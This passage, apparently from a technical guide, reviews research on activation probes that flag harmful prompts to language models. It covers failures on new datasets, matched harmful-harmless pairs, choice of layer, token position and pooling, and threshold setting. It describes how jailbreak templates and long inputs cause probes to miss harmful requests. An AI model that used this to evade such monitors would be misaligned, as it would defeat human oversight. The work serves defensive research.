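Wang and colleagues checked whether another design would avoid the failure. Probes that read the first layer caught 23% to 33% of AdvBench, and those that read the middle layer caught 32% to 46%. The first-layer probes had still scored 94% to 98% on the original datasets, which suggests that surface features were enough there. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the support vector machine on cleaned prompts. Base models, which have had no safety training, gave similar results to chat models. (The paper describes the chat models as slightly better on unseen data, but its own figures show that for only one of the three pairs.)

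Finally, the team asked three of the chat models directly whether each prompt was safe. The models classified at least 96.5% of HarmBench and AdvBench prompts correctly, and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use that understanding. But the harmless prompts in this test were all easy negatives, so the models could also have relied on alarming words. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts and XSTest would have been a fairer comparison.

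### Did the ranking fail, or only the threshold?

HarmBench and AdvBench contain no harmless prompts, so the accuracy reported for them is recall at the threshold fixed during training. Low recall could mean that the probe no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. It could also mean that all scores were lower on the new data, in which case a lower threshold would fix the problem. The Dolly column helps distinguish these explanations.

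The probes' original accuracy of about 99% means that they flagged no more than about 2% of Alpaca, but they flagged 5% to 21% of Dolly while missing most of the harmful prompts. If all scores had simply shifted down together, false alarms would have fallen too. Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful prompts but raise false alarms further.

The figures also put limits on the AUROC. Let $f$ be the share of harmless prompts that the probe flags and $t$ the share of harmful prompts that it flags. Every flagged harmless prompt scores higher than every missed harmful one, so at least $f(1-t)$ of all harmful-harmless pairs are in the wrong order. By the same reasoning, at least $t(1-f)$ are in the right order. Therefore:

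$$t(1-f) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - f(1-t)$$

For Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, the BeaverTailsEval probe had $f = 0.14$ and $t = 0.417$, which puts its AUROC between 0.36 and 0.92. The upper limit ranges from 0.83 to 0.95 across the table's 28 pairings of a probe with a harmful dataset. Since the original accuracy implies an AUROC of at least about 0.97, the ranking got worse in all 28.

It is harder to say how much worse, because one threshold gives only one point on the ROC curve. In 14 of the 28 cases, the probe flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts than of Dolly, which is worse than flagging at random. The ForbiddenQuestions probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench, so catching even one HarmBench prompt would have required flagging more than a tenth of Dolly. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts both followed bell curves of equal width, the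 best of the 28 results would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.73, and half would fall below 0.5. That assumption may be wrong, but Wang and colleagues' claim that the probes generalised badly does not depend on where they set the threshold.

A probe that had mostly learned to recognise questions would produce this pattern. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions are mostly questions, while Alpaca is mostly instructions. AdvBench and HarmBench are also mostly instructions, so the probe would miss them. Dolly includes many ordinary questions, such as how hardwood differs from softwood, and the probe would flag some of those.

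### Are probes at fault, or their training data?

Wang and colleagues argue that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm", because every classifier they tried did so. But they trained all the classifiers on the same kind of data, in which format and vocabulary predicted the label almost perfectly. The data included no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so nothing in training penalised a probe for relying on phrasing. A fairer test would add some of the cleaned prompts to the training data as harmless examples and evaluate the probe on different cleaned prompts.

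*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) partly tests whether broader training data helps. Its probe was also a linear classifier on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and it read the last token of the user's message. The main difference was that Fomin trained it on 16 datasets and tested it on a seventeenth. When AdvBench was held out, the probe flagged 90.8% of AdvBench's harmful requests, compared with 15.2% and 41.7% for the two probes that Wang and colleagues trained on the same model. When Dolly was held out, it flagged only 0.4% of Dolly's harmless prompts. Much of the earlier probes' failure on AdvBench therefore came from narrow training data.

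Fomin's probe still caught only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts. The choice of threshold may explain some of the misses. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), a linear probe on the same model ranked HarmBench prompts above harmless ones with an AUROC of about 0.81, which is far from perfect but much better than chance.

David and Fomin also tested whether a probe works better when the model is asked to classify the input. They added a short instruction to do so after the user's message, then read the activations at the end of that instruction. For Llama, this raised the AUROC on HarmBench to about 0.91. The average gain over nine datasets was up to about 4 points, and the labels "A" and "B" worked as well as "malicious" and "benign". Because the gain did not depend on naming the criterion, they do not claim that the improved probe detects harm itself.

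### Matched pairs

A more demanding test uses matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests that share a topic and a form. For example, one pair might be "How do I read my partner's messages without their knowledge?" and "How do I stop my partner reading my messages without my knowledge?" Schwarz (2026) built 450 such pairs in *The Entanglement Wall*. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand.

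The first version of *The Entanglement Wall*, which Balani and Panda cite, reports that a difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on harmful and harmless prompts from unrelated sources, but only 0.590 to 0.690 on 163 matched pairs. The revised version uses different sets of pairs and five models instead of three, and reports a smaller drop, with an AUROC of 0.701 to 0.860 on its main set of 70 pairs. The size of the drop therefore depends on how the pairs are written and selected, but there was a drop in all four sets and all five models.

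The probe scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model. AUROC was lower because it also compares requests from different pairs. A harmless question about explosives may score higher than a harmful one about fraud, even if each is ranked correctly against its own partner, and then no single threshold works well. Even when Schwarz chose thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 23% to 33%.

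The probes did better on XSTest, which is supposed to be hard, than on the 70 matched pairs. At the threshold from the original training data, they flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless questions but 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in the pairs. XSTest questions often use an alarming word in an innocent sense, whereas the harmless requests in the pairs stay on the sensitive topic. A probe can pass one kind of hard negative and fail the other, so someone building a probe needs both kinds.

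Schwarz repeated the experiment with text-only classifiers that used weighted counts of words or short character strings. The probes in the first two columns are differences of means on five models, and the probes in the last column are classifiers trained on three of those models.

| AUROC | Broad training, broad test | Broad training, matched test | Matched training, matched test |
|---|---|---|---|
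| Activation probes | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Word counts | 0.976 | 0.535 | 0.955 |
| Character strings | 0.987 | 0.567 | 0.954 |

The middle column is the best evidence here that the probes use more than vocabulary. After the same kind of broad training, the word and character classifiers fell almost to chance on matched pairs. The activation probes also became much worse at ranking the pairs, but they stayed above chance. If they had learned only which words were alarming, they should have fallen about as far as the classifiers.

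Training on matched pairs raised the probes' scores to 0.98 or more, as the last column shows, which suggests that the problem lies in the training data. But these scores do not show that the probes had learned to recognise harm. A classifier based on word counts reached 0.955 on the same task, so the pairs still contained verbal clues to the labels. When Schwarz combined the text classifiers with the activation probes, the activations added nothing measurable. An automated judge also found that the two requests had the same form in only 72% of pairs.

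Balani and Panda's English results have a similar weakness. They trained and tested probes on XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, using cross-validation, and got an AUROC of 0.997 on Qwen2.5-7B. This shows that a probe can separate hard negatives from unsafe prompts when its training data include hard negatives. They ruled out length as an explanation but did not report a baseline trained on the counts of individual words. Such a classifier could learn from one XSTest question which nouns make "kill" innocent in another.

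The first version of *The Entanglement Wall* tested whether what classifiers learn from matched pairs generalizes to other prompts. When Schwarz set the threshold of pair-trained classifiers to catch 95% of the harmful requests in the pairs, the classifiers also flagged 80% to 100% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Training only on matched pairs can therefore stop a classifier from learning one narrow rule but teach it another.

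A broader and more carefully labelled collection gave better results. Schwarz assembled 4,082 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories and fitted a whitened difference of means to about three quarters of them:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_H - \mu_N)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each class. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely for reasons unrelated to the label, probably including topic. This probe was not trained on matched pairs, but it had an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs and ranked the harmful request higher in every pair. At a threshold that Schwarz fixed on the reference collection, it caught 94% to 97% of the harmful requests and flagged 16% to 26% of the harmless ones.

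This is the strongest evidence against giving up on probes, but the training data, chat template and token averaging all changed along with the formula, so nobody can say which change helped. Schwarz also chose the method for the threshold test after seeing how well it ranked the pairs, so the result is somewhat optimistic. On the other three sets of pairs, the method flagged fewer harmless requests but caught only 81% to 91% of the harmful ones.

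### Holding out whole datasets

Matched pairs test whether a probe can tell harm from topic, but not whether it will work on prompts from a new source. Fomin tested performance on new sources with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which involves training $K$ probes for $K$ datasets, each on all but one dataset, and testing each probe on the dataset left out of its training.

Fomin's collection had about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which he merged because they used the same system prompts. It covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden instructions, and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions placed in text such as an email that an AI agent will process. Six of the resulting 17 datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. In ordinary cross-validation, every dataset contributes to both training and testing, so a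 probe can label prompts from these 11 datasets correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. This is easy to do, since a classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset from the final-layer activations was right 89% of the time.

| AUROC | Ordinary cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
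| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Overall figures like these can hide total failures. On InjecAgent, a dataset of prompt injections against agents, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks on Llama and none on the smaller Qwen model.

The obvious explanation for the drop is that the probes had learned to recognise datasets. Fomin tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. He trained a classifier on these features and compared the weight of each feature, $w_j$, with its weight when dataset $i$ was missing from training:

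$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means the feature mattered about as much whichever dataset was missing. A low or negative value means its usefulness depended on one particular dataset. On Llama, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features fell below 0.5, and Fomin calls these shortcuts. But removing all 14 changed the overall AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for their loss. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop.

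This result suggests that deleting a few bad features would not fix the probe, but the probe could still rely on dataset identity through many features. Fomin therefore removed the 16 directions that best predicted which dataset a prompt came from. Accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The change varied widely between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on one prompt-injection dataset and a loss of 34.4 on another. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, which would explain why none of the seven standard remedies he tried closed the gap.

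Some of the gap may have little to do with shortcuts. Holding out a dataset can remove the only training examples of one kind of attack, and a probe may then fail because the attack is new to it. The overall AUROC also combines scores from 17 separately trained probes. Fomin notes that the best threshold varied widely between them, so some prompts may rank wrongly only because their probe generally gives higher scores. David and Fomin later ranked the malicious prompts in each dataset against one shared set of harmless prompts, which makes the results for different datasets easier to compare.

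### Building and testing the dataset

The builder can run the quickest checks before collecting any activations. The builder should train and test two classifiers on the same splits as the probe, one using only prompt length and the other using only words and short phrases. Repeating this with shuffled labels shows what score to expect by chance. If the word-and-phrase classifier already scores 0.98, no probe result on that data can show that the probe detects harm rather than wording, and the builder should change the examples before trying another classifier.

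The main change is to write a harmless counterpart for each harmful request. The same person or model should write both, since differences in authorship leave clues. Both classes should include questions and instructions, have similar lengths and end with the same punctuation. Pairs that use nearly the same words in different roles, like the example about a partner's messages, are especially useful because word counts barely distinguish the two requests. A second person should label the pairs independently, a step that Schwarz's study lacked. Both members of a pair must go in the same split, or the probe will be tested on requests whose counterparts it saw in training. *AASE*, a framework for safety probes, also uses paired training to separate the safety signal from topic and style.

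Matched pairs should supplement the ordinary training data, not replace it, because Schwarz's pair-trained classifiers did so badly on XSTest. The harmless class then contains everyday requests, innocent uses of alarming words, and legitimate questions on sensitive topics. The word-count classifier is worth running again at this stage, because the matched pairs may still contain clues that a human reviewer missed.

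For testing, the builder sets aside several whole datasets and at least one set of matched pairs, and does not use them to choose the layer, the classifier or the threshold. Datasets that share a template or many near-identical prompts count as one. The results for each held-out dataset should include the AUROC against a common set of harmless prompts, as well as recall and false positives at the fixed threshold. Together, these show whether the probe has stopped ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones or the threshold is in the wrong place. The word-count classifier should go through the same tests, since a probe is only worth its extra complexity if it does better than word counts on data where wording does not reveal the label.

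## Choosing the layer, the token position and the pooling rule

A language model computes one activation vector for each token at each layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 50-token request produces 1,600 vectors, and a probe has to turn them into one score. Whoever builds the probe chooses a layer and one or more tokens. If they choose several tokens, they also need a pooling rule to combine them.

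The choice of layer, token position and pooling rule hardly matters on familiar prompts, but differences appear when the inputs change. Mishra and colleagues tested probes at two token positions in 15 models, with training sets of several sizes, and every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on held-out prompts from familiar sources.

### Which layer to read

Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on which token it is. A linear probe on these vectors gives each word piece a fixed score, so averaging the scores over a prompt amounts to a weighted word count. Attention then lets each token take in information from earlier ones. One attention step could be enough for the last token's vector to include the fact that "kill" appeared earlier in the prompt. Identifying the target as a Python process probably takes several steps, because the model has to connect the verb to its object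 and interpret the object as software.

Probes should therefore be able to read surface cues in early layers, but harder distinctions only in later ones. Balani and Panda found this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, where the best layer for English prompts was 13 with easy negatives and 23 with hard ones. *NeuroBreak* (2025) reports a similar trend for harmful prompts strengthened with attack techniques. Probe accuracy rose from 76% in shallow layers to a peak of 93% in later ones.

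A builder who compares layers on easy data may therefore choose one that is too early. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz chose the layer with the highest AUROC on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts for each model, and took the earliest layer in a tie. Those prompts form 10,000 harmful-harmless pairs, so a difference of 0.001 in AUROC is ten pairs, and one unusual prompt can decide which layer is chosen. The selected layer was about a third of the way up in Llama and three quarters in the larger Qwen model. On matched pairs, Llama's probe had the lowest AUROC of the five models (0.701) and the larger Qwen's had the highest (0.860). The models also differ in size and training, so this is only weak evidence that the early layer was a poor choice.

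The last layer is also a risky default. David and Fomin trained probes with four pooling rules at two late layers in each of three models, and tested them on datasets left out of training. The earlier layer had the higher AUROC in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 4.8 points. The final layers prepare the next word of output, so they may retain less of the information that separates the prompts.

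The best depth also varies between models. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that probes for detecting whether an agent has read a planted instruction worked best at a very early layer in Qwen3.5-9B but at a late layer in Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-31B and Kimi-K3. A rule such as "read two thirds of the way up" would have suited only some of these models.

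Reading several layers avoids having to pick one. *ForeSight* (2026), a method for forecasting harmfulness early, combines signals from across Llama-3.1-8B. Its mean F1 score, which balances recall against false alarms, was 73.1 across its test datasets, compared with 59.9 for the "best" single-layer probe. (A probe on the last layer scored 60.9, so the "best" layer was presumably chosen by a measure other than this average.) But ForeSight also discards most of the features in the activations. On another model, that step alone raised F1 from 80.0 to 86.7, so the extra layers may account for only part of the gain.

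### How position and layer interact

Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect harm at the last instruction token and expected refusal at the last template token. Mishra and colleagues measured where in the stack this difference arises. For two models A and B, they took the prompts that one model refused and the other answered. On those prompts, $\pi_{AB}$ is the AUROC with which the probe on A predicts A's refusals, and $\pi_{BA}$ is the same for B. They then computed:

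$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If the two probes gave each prompt the same score, that score would predict A's refusals as well as it predicted B's answers, so the two AUROCs would add up to 1 and $\Pi$ would be 0. A positive $\Pi$ means that each probe's scores track its own model's decisions. For comparison, the probability that the model's reply opens with a refusal word had a $\Pi$ of 0.45.

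At the last template token, $\Pi$ was at most 0.01 in the first 30% of layers and 0.23 to 0.26 in the last 30%, so the probe's output at that position is nearly independent of the model's decision in early layers but not in late ones. On reworded prompts, the probe's output began to follow the model's refusals at about the same depth where the probe began to catch more harmful prompts than the model refused. No layer at either position was both independent of the model's refusals and better than them at identifying harmful prompts.

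The amount of training data also changed the result. At the same false-alarm rate, a linear probe at the last template token caught 8 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the model refused when trained on 100 examples per class, but 2.5 points fewer when trained on 2,000. Its $\Pi$ fell from 0.25 to 0.12. With more harm labels, the probe seems to have learned to rely less on the coming refusal, which had been its most useful signal.

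Late layers at the last template token are better for catching more of the prompts that the model nearly refused. The last instruction token is better for a check that can still work when refusal fails, but it needs more labels. With 2,000 examples per class, a linear probe at that token handled persuasively framed prompts well, with an AUROC 0.11 higher than that of a text classifier trained on the same examples. The classifier used sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that summarise a text's meaning.

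### Harm that the final token no longer shows

Both of these positions are at the end of the prompt, and a jailbreak can place a lot of text around the harmful request. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested whether a probe at the final prompt token still detects the request. Balani and Panda cite the work as evidence that signs of harm can appear at earlier tokens and disappear before the final one.

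The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a system in which a probe on the final prompt token determines whether a stronger refusal mechanism turns on. If the probe misses a harmful request, that mechanism does not run. The training data contained only plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda tested the probes on new Sorry-Bench requests, on the same requests inside jailbreak templates from HarmBench, and on harmless XSTest questions.

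| Share flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, plain | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest questions | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the wrapped requests, but it would also flag more harmless questions, and the probes already flag about a quarter to a third of those. A larger probe did not reliably help. When Doda widened the probe's internal layer from 64 to 1,024 units, detection of wrapped requests rose to 78.0% on Llama but fell to 55.7% on OLMo3.

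Doda then ran the same probes on every token of the jailbreaks they had missed. Doda could locate the original request word for word in 279 of the 696 missed prompts, and in all of these the probe's score crossed the threshold somewhere within the request. On Llama, the highest score within the request was typically 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the final token. Scores for plain harmful requests stayed high through the final token, so Doda concludes that the jailbreak wrapper hides evidence that was visible earlier.

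The control on harmless prompts weakens that conclusion, because the highest token score in an XSTest question also averaged 0.998 on Llama. On all three models, flagging a prompt whenever any token crossed the threshold caught every jailbreak but also flagged every XSTest question. A high score inside the harmful request is therefore poor evidence that the probe recognised harm there. The probes were trained only on final tokens, so their scores at other tokens may mean little. The experiment shows that final-token probes miss wrapped requests, but not whether a harm signal was present and then lost.

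A second method gives better evidence that the earlier tokens are useful. Doda compressed each token's activation to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as a series of switches between a few hidden states. One was fitted to plain harmful prompts and the other to plain harmless ones. Write $P_H(z)$ for the likelihood of a sequence $z$ of $T$ compressed activations under the harmful-prompt model, and $P_N(z)$ for its likelihood under the harmless-prompt model. The score is then:

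$$S_{\text{HMM}} = \frac{\ln P_H(z) - \ln P_N(z)}{T}$$

This method caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks, including 652 of the 696 that the final-token probes had missed, and flagged 6% to 15% of XSTest. Its training data contained no jailbreaks. However, the test included no harmless requests inside the same templates, so the method may be detecting the templates. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

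### Adding an instruction before the reading

The builder can also create a new token position by adding text after the user's message. David and Fomin, of the security vendor Zenity, add a classification instruction of about 29 tokens, which the model can process without processing the user's message again. They discard the instruction after reading the activations, so it does not change the model's reply.

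They used 13 benchmarks, nine with malicious prompts and four with only harmless ones, and held out each of the nine in turn. To find out which part of the instruction helped, they compared several kinds of added text. The table shows the change in AUROC, then in recall at a 1% false positive rate, both in percentage points relative to adding no text.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
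|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 / −9.1 | +0.8 / +4.7 | +0.6 / +17.3 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 / −8.4 | +1.2 / +4.2 | +2.7 / +17.6 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 / +19.6 | +0.6 / +4.5 | +3.2 / +24.2 |

The labels A and B did about as well as the real labels for overall ranking, so David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify accounts for most of the improvement in ranking. The classification criterion also matters, because asking Llama to classify the message by length lowered AUROC by 1.6 points. The choice of labels mattered more at a strict threshold, where the real labels raised Llama's recall by about 20 points and A and B lowered it by 8. David and Fomin consider the size of these recall changes uncertain, but the real labels beat A and B on all nine datasets for both Llama and Gemma.

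The largest improvement was in transfer between sources on Gemma. A difference-of-means direction was built from all but one source of malicious prompts and tested on the remaining source. AUROC was 0.74 without added text and about 0.93 with any added text, even an irrelevant fact about the ocean. Without added text, the directions from different sources were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. Adding a classification instruction raised the average similarity to 0.90.

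This matters mainly to a builder who uses a simple direction. Gemma's trained linear probe averaged about 0.92 on unseen datasets with nothing added. Llama and Qwen also had little room to improve, since their directions already transferred at 0.93 and 0.96.

Part of the benefit of the malicious-or-benign instruction can also come from compensating for a poor choice of layer. With probes that pool over all tokens, the instruction raised AUROC by 1.9 to 4.6 points at Gemma's layer 47, depending on the pooling rule, but by only 0.9 to 1.4 points at layer 40, where the same probes started higher.

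David and Fomin do not claim that the probe measures true harmfulness. They took some of their harmless prompts from ordinary chat and instruction datasets, so these gains do not show that the instruction helps a probe separate harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic.

### Five pooling rules

A probe applied to many tokens gives each one a score, such as $s_j = w^\top x_j + b$ for token $j$ of an $n$-token input. The pooling rule then turns these scores into a single score $S$.

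| Rule | Score for the whole input |
|---|---|
| Mean | $S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$ |
| Exponential moving average | $E_0 = 0,\quad E_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)E_{j-1},\quad S = \max_j E_j$ |
| Attention | $S = \sum_{j} a_j\, v^\top x_j,\quad a_j = \dfrac{e^{q^\top x_j}}{\sum_k e^{q^\top x_k}}$ |
| Maximum | $S = \max_j s_j$ |
| Rolling window | $S = \max_{t \ge w} \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} s_j$ |

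The exponential moving average is a running score in which older tokens count less. Kramár and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$, so each new token contributes half of the running score. Attention pooling learns a vector $v$ that scores each token and a vector $q$ that determines the token's weight. The weights add up to 1. The rolling window averages each run of $w$ neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average.

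Researchers also combine these rules. Kramár and colleagues use attention weights inside windows of ten tokens, and their MultiMax probe sums the maxima of several separate scores. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a variant that takes an average over all windows, weighted toward the high-scoring ones, instead of keeping only the highest.

### A worked example

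Suppose an input has 100,000 tokens. Twenty neighbouring tokens contain a harmful request and score 5, the rest score −1, and the probe flags any input that scores above 0. Mean pooling gives:

$$S = \frac{20 \times 5 + 99{,}980 \times (-1)}{100{,}000} = -0.9988$$

An input with no harmful tokens would score −1, so the request has almost no effect. The maximum and the average of a ten-token window inside the request are both 5. The moving average rises from −1 to 4.25 within three harmful tokens.

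With attention pooling, the score depends on how much extra weight the harmful tokens get. Suppose $q^\top x_j$ is 4 higher for each harmful token than for an ordinary one, which gives it about 55 times the weight. In a 1,000-token input, the twenty harmful tokens get 53% of the total weight and the score is 2.2. In a 100,000-token input, they get 1.1% and the score is −0.94. The probe therefore detects the request in the short input but misses it in the long one. Kramár and colleagues observed this failure on very long inputs.

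Maximum pooling has the opposite problem, because every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token crosses the threshold with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of flagging a harmless input of $n$ tokens is:

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at one in a million, this is 0.1% for an input of 1,000 tokens and 63% for an input of a million. Keeping the rate at 0.1% for the longer input would require a per-token rate of about one in a billion. High scores in real text tend to cluster, so the rate rises less steeply with length than the formula suggests.

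A rolling window protects against isolated errors. If one harmless token scores 5 and its neighbours score −1, the highest ten-token average is −0.4, which is below the threshold. The moving average would reach 2 and flag the input. However, the window can miss a very short harmful passage, because with the same neighbouring scores it takes two tokens scoring 5 to flag the input.

### What pooling changes in practice

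Kramár and colleagues provide the clearest comparison on short inputs, because their moving-average probe and mean-pooled linear probe are trained identically and differ only in the pooling rule applied at use. On short cyberattack prompts altered with known jailbreaks, mean pooling missed 70.5% and the moving average missed 3.0%. But the moving average flagged 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8.2% for the mean. An attention probe missed 2.4% of the jailbreaks and flagged 3.3% of those conversations, but it also passed the activations through a small neural network first, so pooling may not explain all of its advantage.

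The pooling rule used in training matters as well as the one used when the probe is applied. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with attention pooling and tested it with maximum pooling. It flagged 17.5% of short harmless security questions and missed 8.4% of short attacks. A probe trained with maximum pooling flagged 4.7% of the harmless questions but missed 15.3% of the attacks. In a more extreme mismatch, Doda trained a probe on final tokens and applied it to all tokens, and maximum pooling failed on every XSTest question.

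Pooling is less clearly useful on short texts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compared the options for a difference-of-means compliance detector on texts of at most 512 tokens. Reading only the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for maximum pooling and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. By contrast, in David and Fomin's tests on unseen datasets, Llama's last-token probe averaged about 0.90 with nothing added, while the four probes that pooled over all tokens scored between 0.92 and 0.93. Their probes were trained with pooling, which may partly explain the difference.

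Studies also disagree about attention and mean pooling. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) found that learned attention gave the best safety probe of four designs on a small Llama model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention pooling did consistently worse than mean pooling when the training classes were unbalanced. An attention probe has to learn which tokens matter as well as how to score them, and a few harmful examples may not be enough to learn both. Mean pooling is therefore a reasonable starting point when harmful examples are scarce and inputs are short.

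### Making the three choices together

The best layer at one token position may not be the best at another, so the builder should compare combinations of layer, position and pooling rule. Five or six layers spread through the model, two positions and two or three pooling rules give a manageable number of combinations. The builder scores each one on whole datasets left out of training and on matched pairs, then tests the best one once on data that was not used to choose it.

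*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data. This keeps the choice from biasing the final test, but on easy training data it could favour a layer where the probe relies on surface cues. *TRACE* (2026) chooses a layer on one dataset of model responses and checks on a second that the layer still predicts harm. If several neighbouring layers perform about equally well, one from the middle of that range is safer than an isolated peak, which may be due to chance.

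Before settling on a pooling rule, the builder should test how it handles input length by adding increasing amounts of ordinary text to the same harmful and harmless requests and plotting the scores. If harmful requests score lower as the text grows, the rule is diluting the signal, and if harmless ones score higher, it is accumulating false alarms. Retraining the probe from different random starting points is also worthwhile, but it matters less than the probe's design. Across Kramár and colleagues' test sets, picking the best of 100 starting points on validation data lowered a weighted error measure by 0.008 on average, while changing from the mean-pooled linear probe to the best design lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025.

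## Setting the threshold and watching for false alarms

An operator sets a probe's threshold using the prompts they have, then applies it to new inputs that may score differently. Even if the probe ranks the new inputs as well as it ranked the old ones, it can miss most of the harmful requests or raise far too many false alarms at that threshold.

### When every score moves

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0, and its scores for harmful requests follow one with a mean of 3. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The gap between a random harmful score and a random harmless one then has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution:

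$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.983$$

A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless requests and 75% of the harmful ones. The table shows what happens if the operator keeps that threshold while the scores change.

| Change in scores | AUROC | False positives | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1% | 75% |
| All fall by 1.5 | 0.983 | 0.006% | 20% |
| All rise by 1 | 0.983 | 9% | 95% |
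| Only harmful scores fall by 1.5 | 0.856 | 1% | 20% |

Adding the same number to every score leaves their order unchanged, so AUROC stays the same. If all scores fall by 1.5, recall drops to 20%, but lowering the threshold to 0.83 restores the original 1% false-alarm rate and 75% recall. If only the harmful scores fall by 1.5, as they might under a new jailbreak, recall also drops to 20%, but lowering the threshold to catch more harmful requests pushes the false-alarm rate above 1%.

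Recall at 1% false positives can hide this problem. Researchers often compute it with a threshold chosen on the test set itself, so in this example it is still 75% after all the scores have moved. That is the recall the probe could reach if its threshold were correctly reset. To test whether an old threshold still works, researchers have to set it on one dataset and apply it to another.

For 15 models, Mishra and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many clean harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about 1%. They then applied the detectors, at the same thresholds, to harmless prompts that contained alarming words or jailbreak-style wrapping. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class flagged 35% of these prompts, while the typical model refused 4.5%. The probe also flagged 72% of the persuasively framed harmful prompts that the models had answered.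 This is weak evidence of a large detection-refusal gap, because the probe was not selective enough to avoid flagging a third of similar harmless prompts.

Llama Guard 3, Meta's separate safety classifier, had the opposite problem at its default threshold. Rewording lowered its AUROC against ordinary harmless prompts by at most 0.03. But it flagged only 11% of the requests it had flagged in plain form once they had a persuasive framing. A lower threshold would catch more of these but also raise more false alarms. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold on clean harmless prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 37% of the reworded harmless ones.

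Resetting the threshold does not always help. The same study tested Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' classifier, on harmful and harmless requests wrapped in the same kinds of jailbreaks. At the published threshold, the Qwen3-32B version missed 80% of the harmful requests and flagged 3% of the harmless ones. The Gemma-3-12B version missed 11% and flagged 79%. For every model, the two error rates summed to between 78% and 96%, close to the 100% that random flagging would give, so moving the threshold would mostly exchange one kind of error for the other.

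### Rare harm and many false alarms

Even a threshold that works as intended can produce mostly false alarms, because harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. A million requests then include 100 harmful ones, and a probe with 75% recall and 1% false positives raises 75 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is:

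$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The probe's precision here is 0.7%, meaning about one alarm in 134 is correct. On a test set that is half harmful, the same probe would have a precision of 99%.

Raising the threshold is an expensive way to fix this. With the bell curves above, about half the alarms are correct at a threshold of 4.25, but the probe then catches only 11 of the 100 harmful requests. The operator can instead treat an alarm as a reason to look again. A larger model that checks each alarm would read about 10,000 requests, 1% of the traffic. If a false alarm blocks the user's request, however, 9,999 people get a wrongful refusal in exchange for 75 catches. (Some of the 75 may be requests that the model would have refused anyway.)

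### High AUROC, low recall

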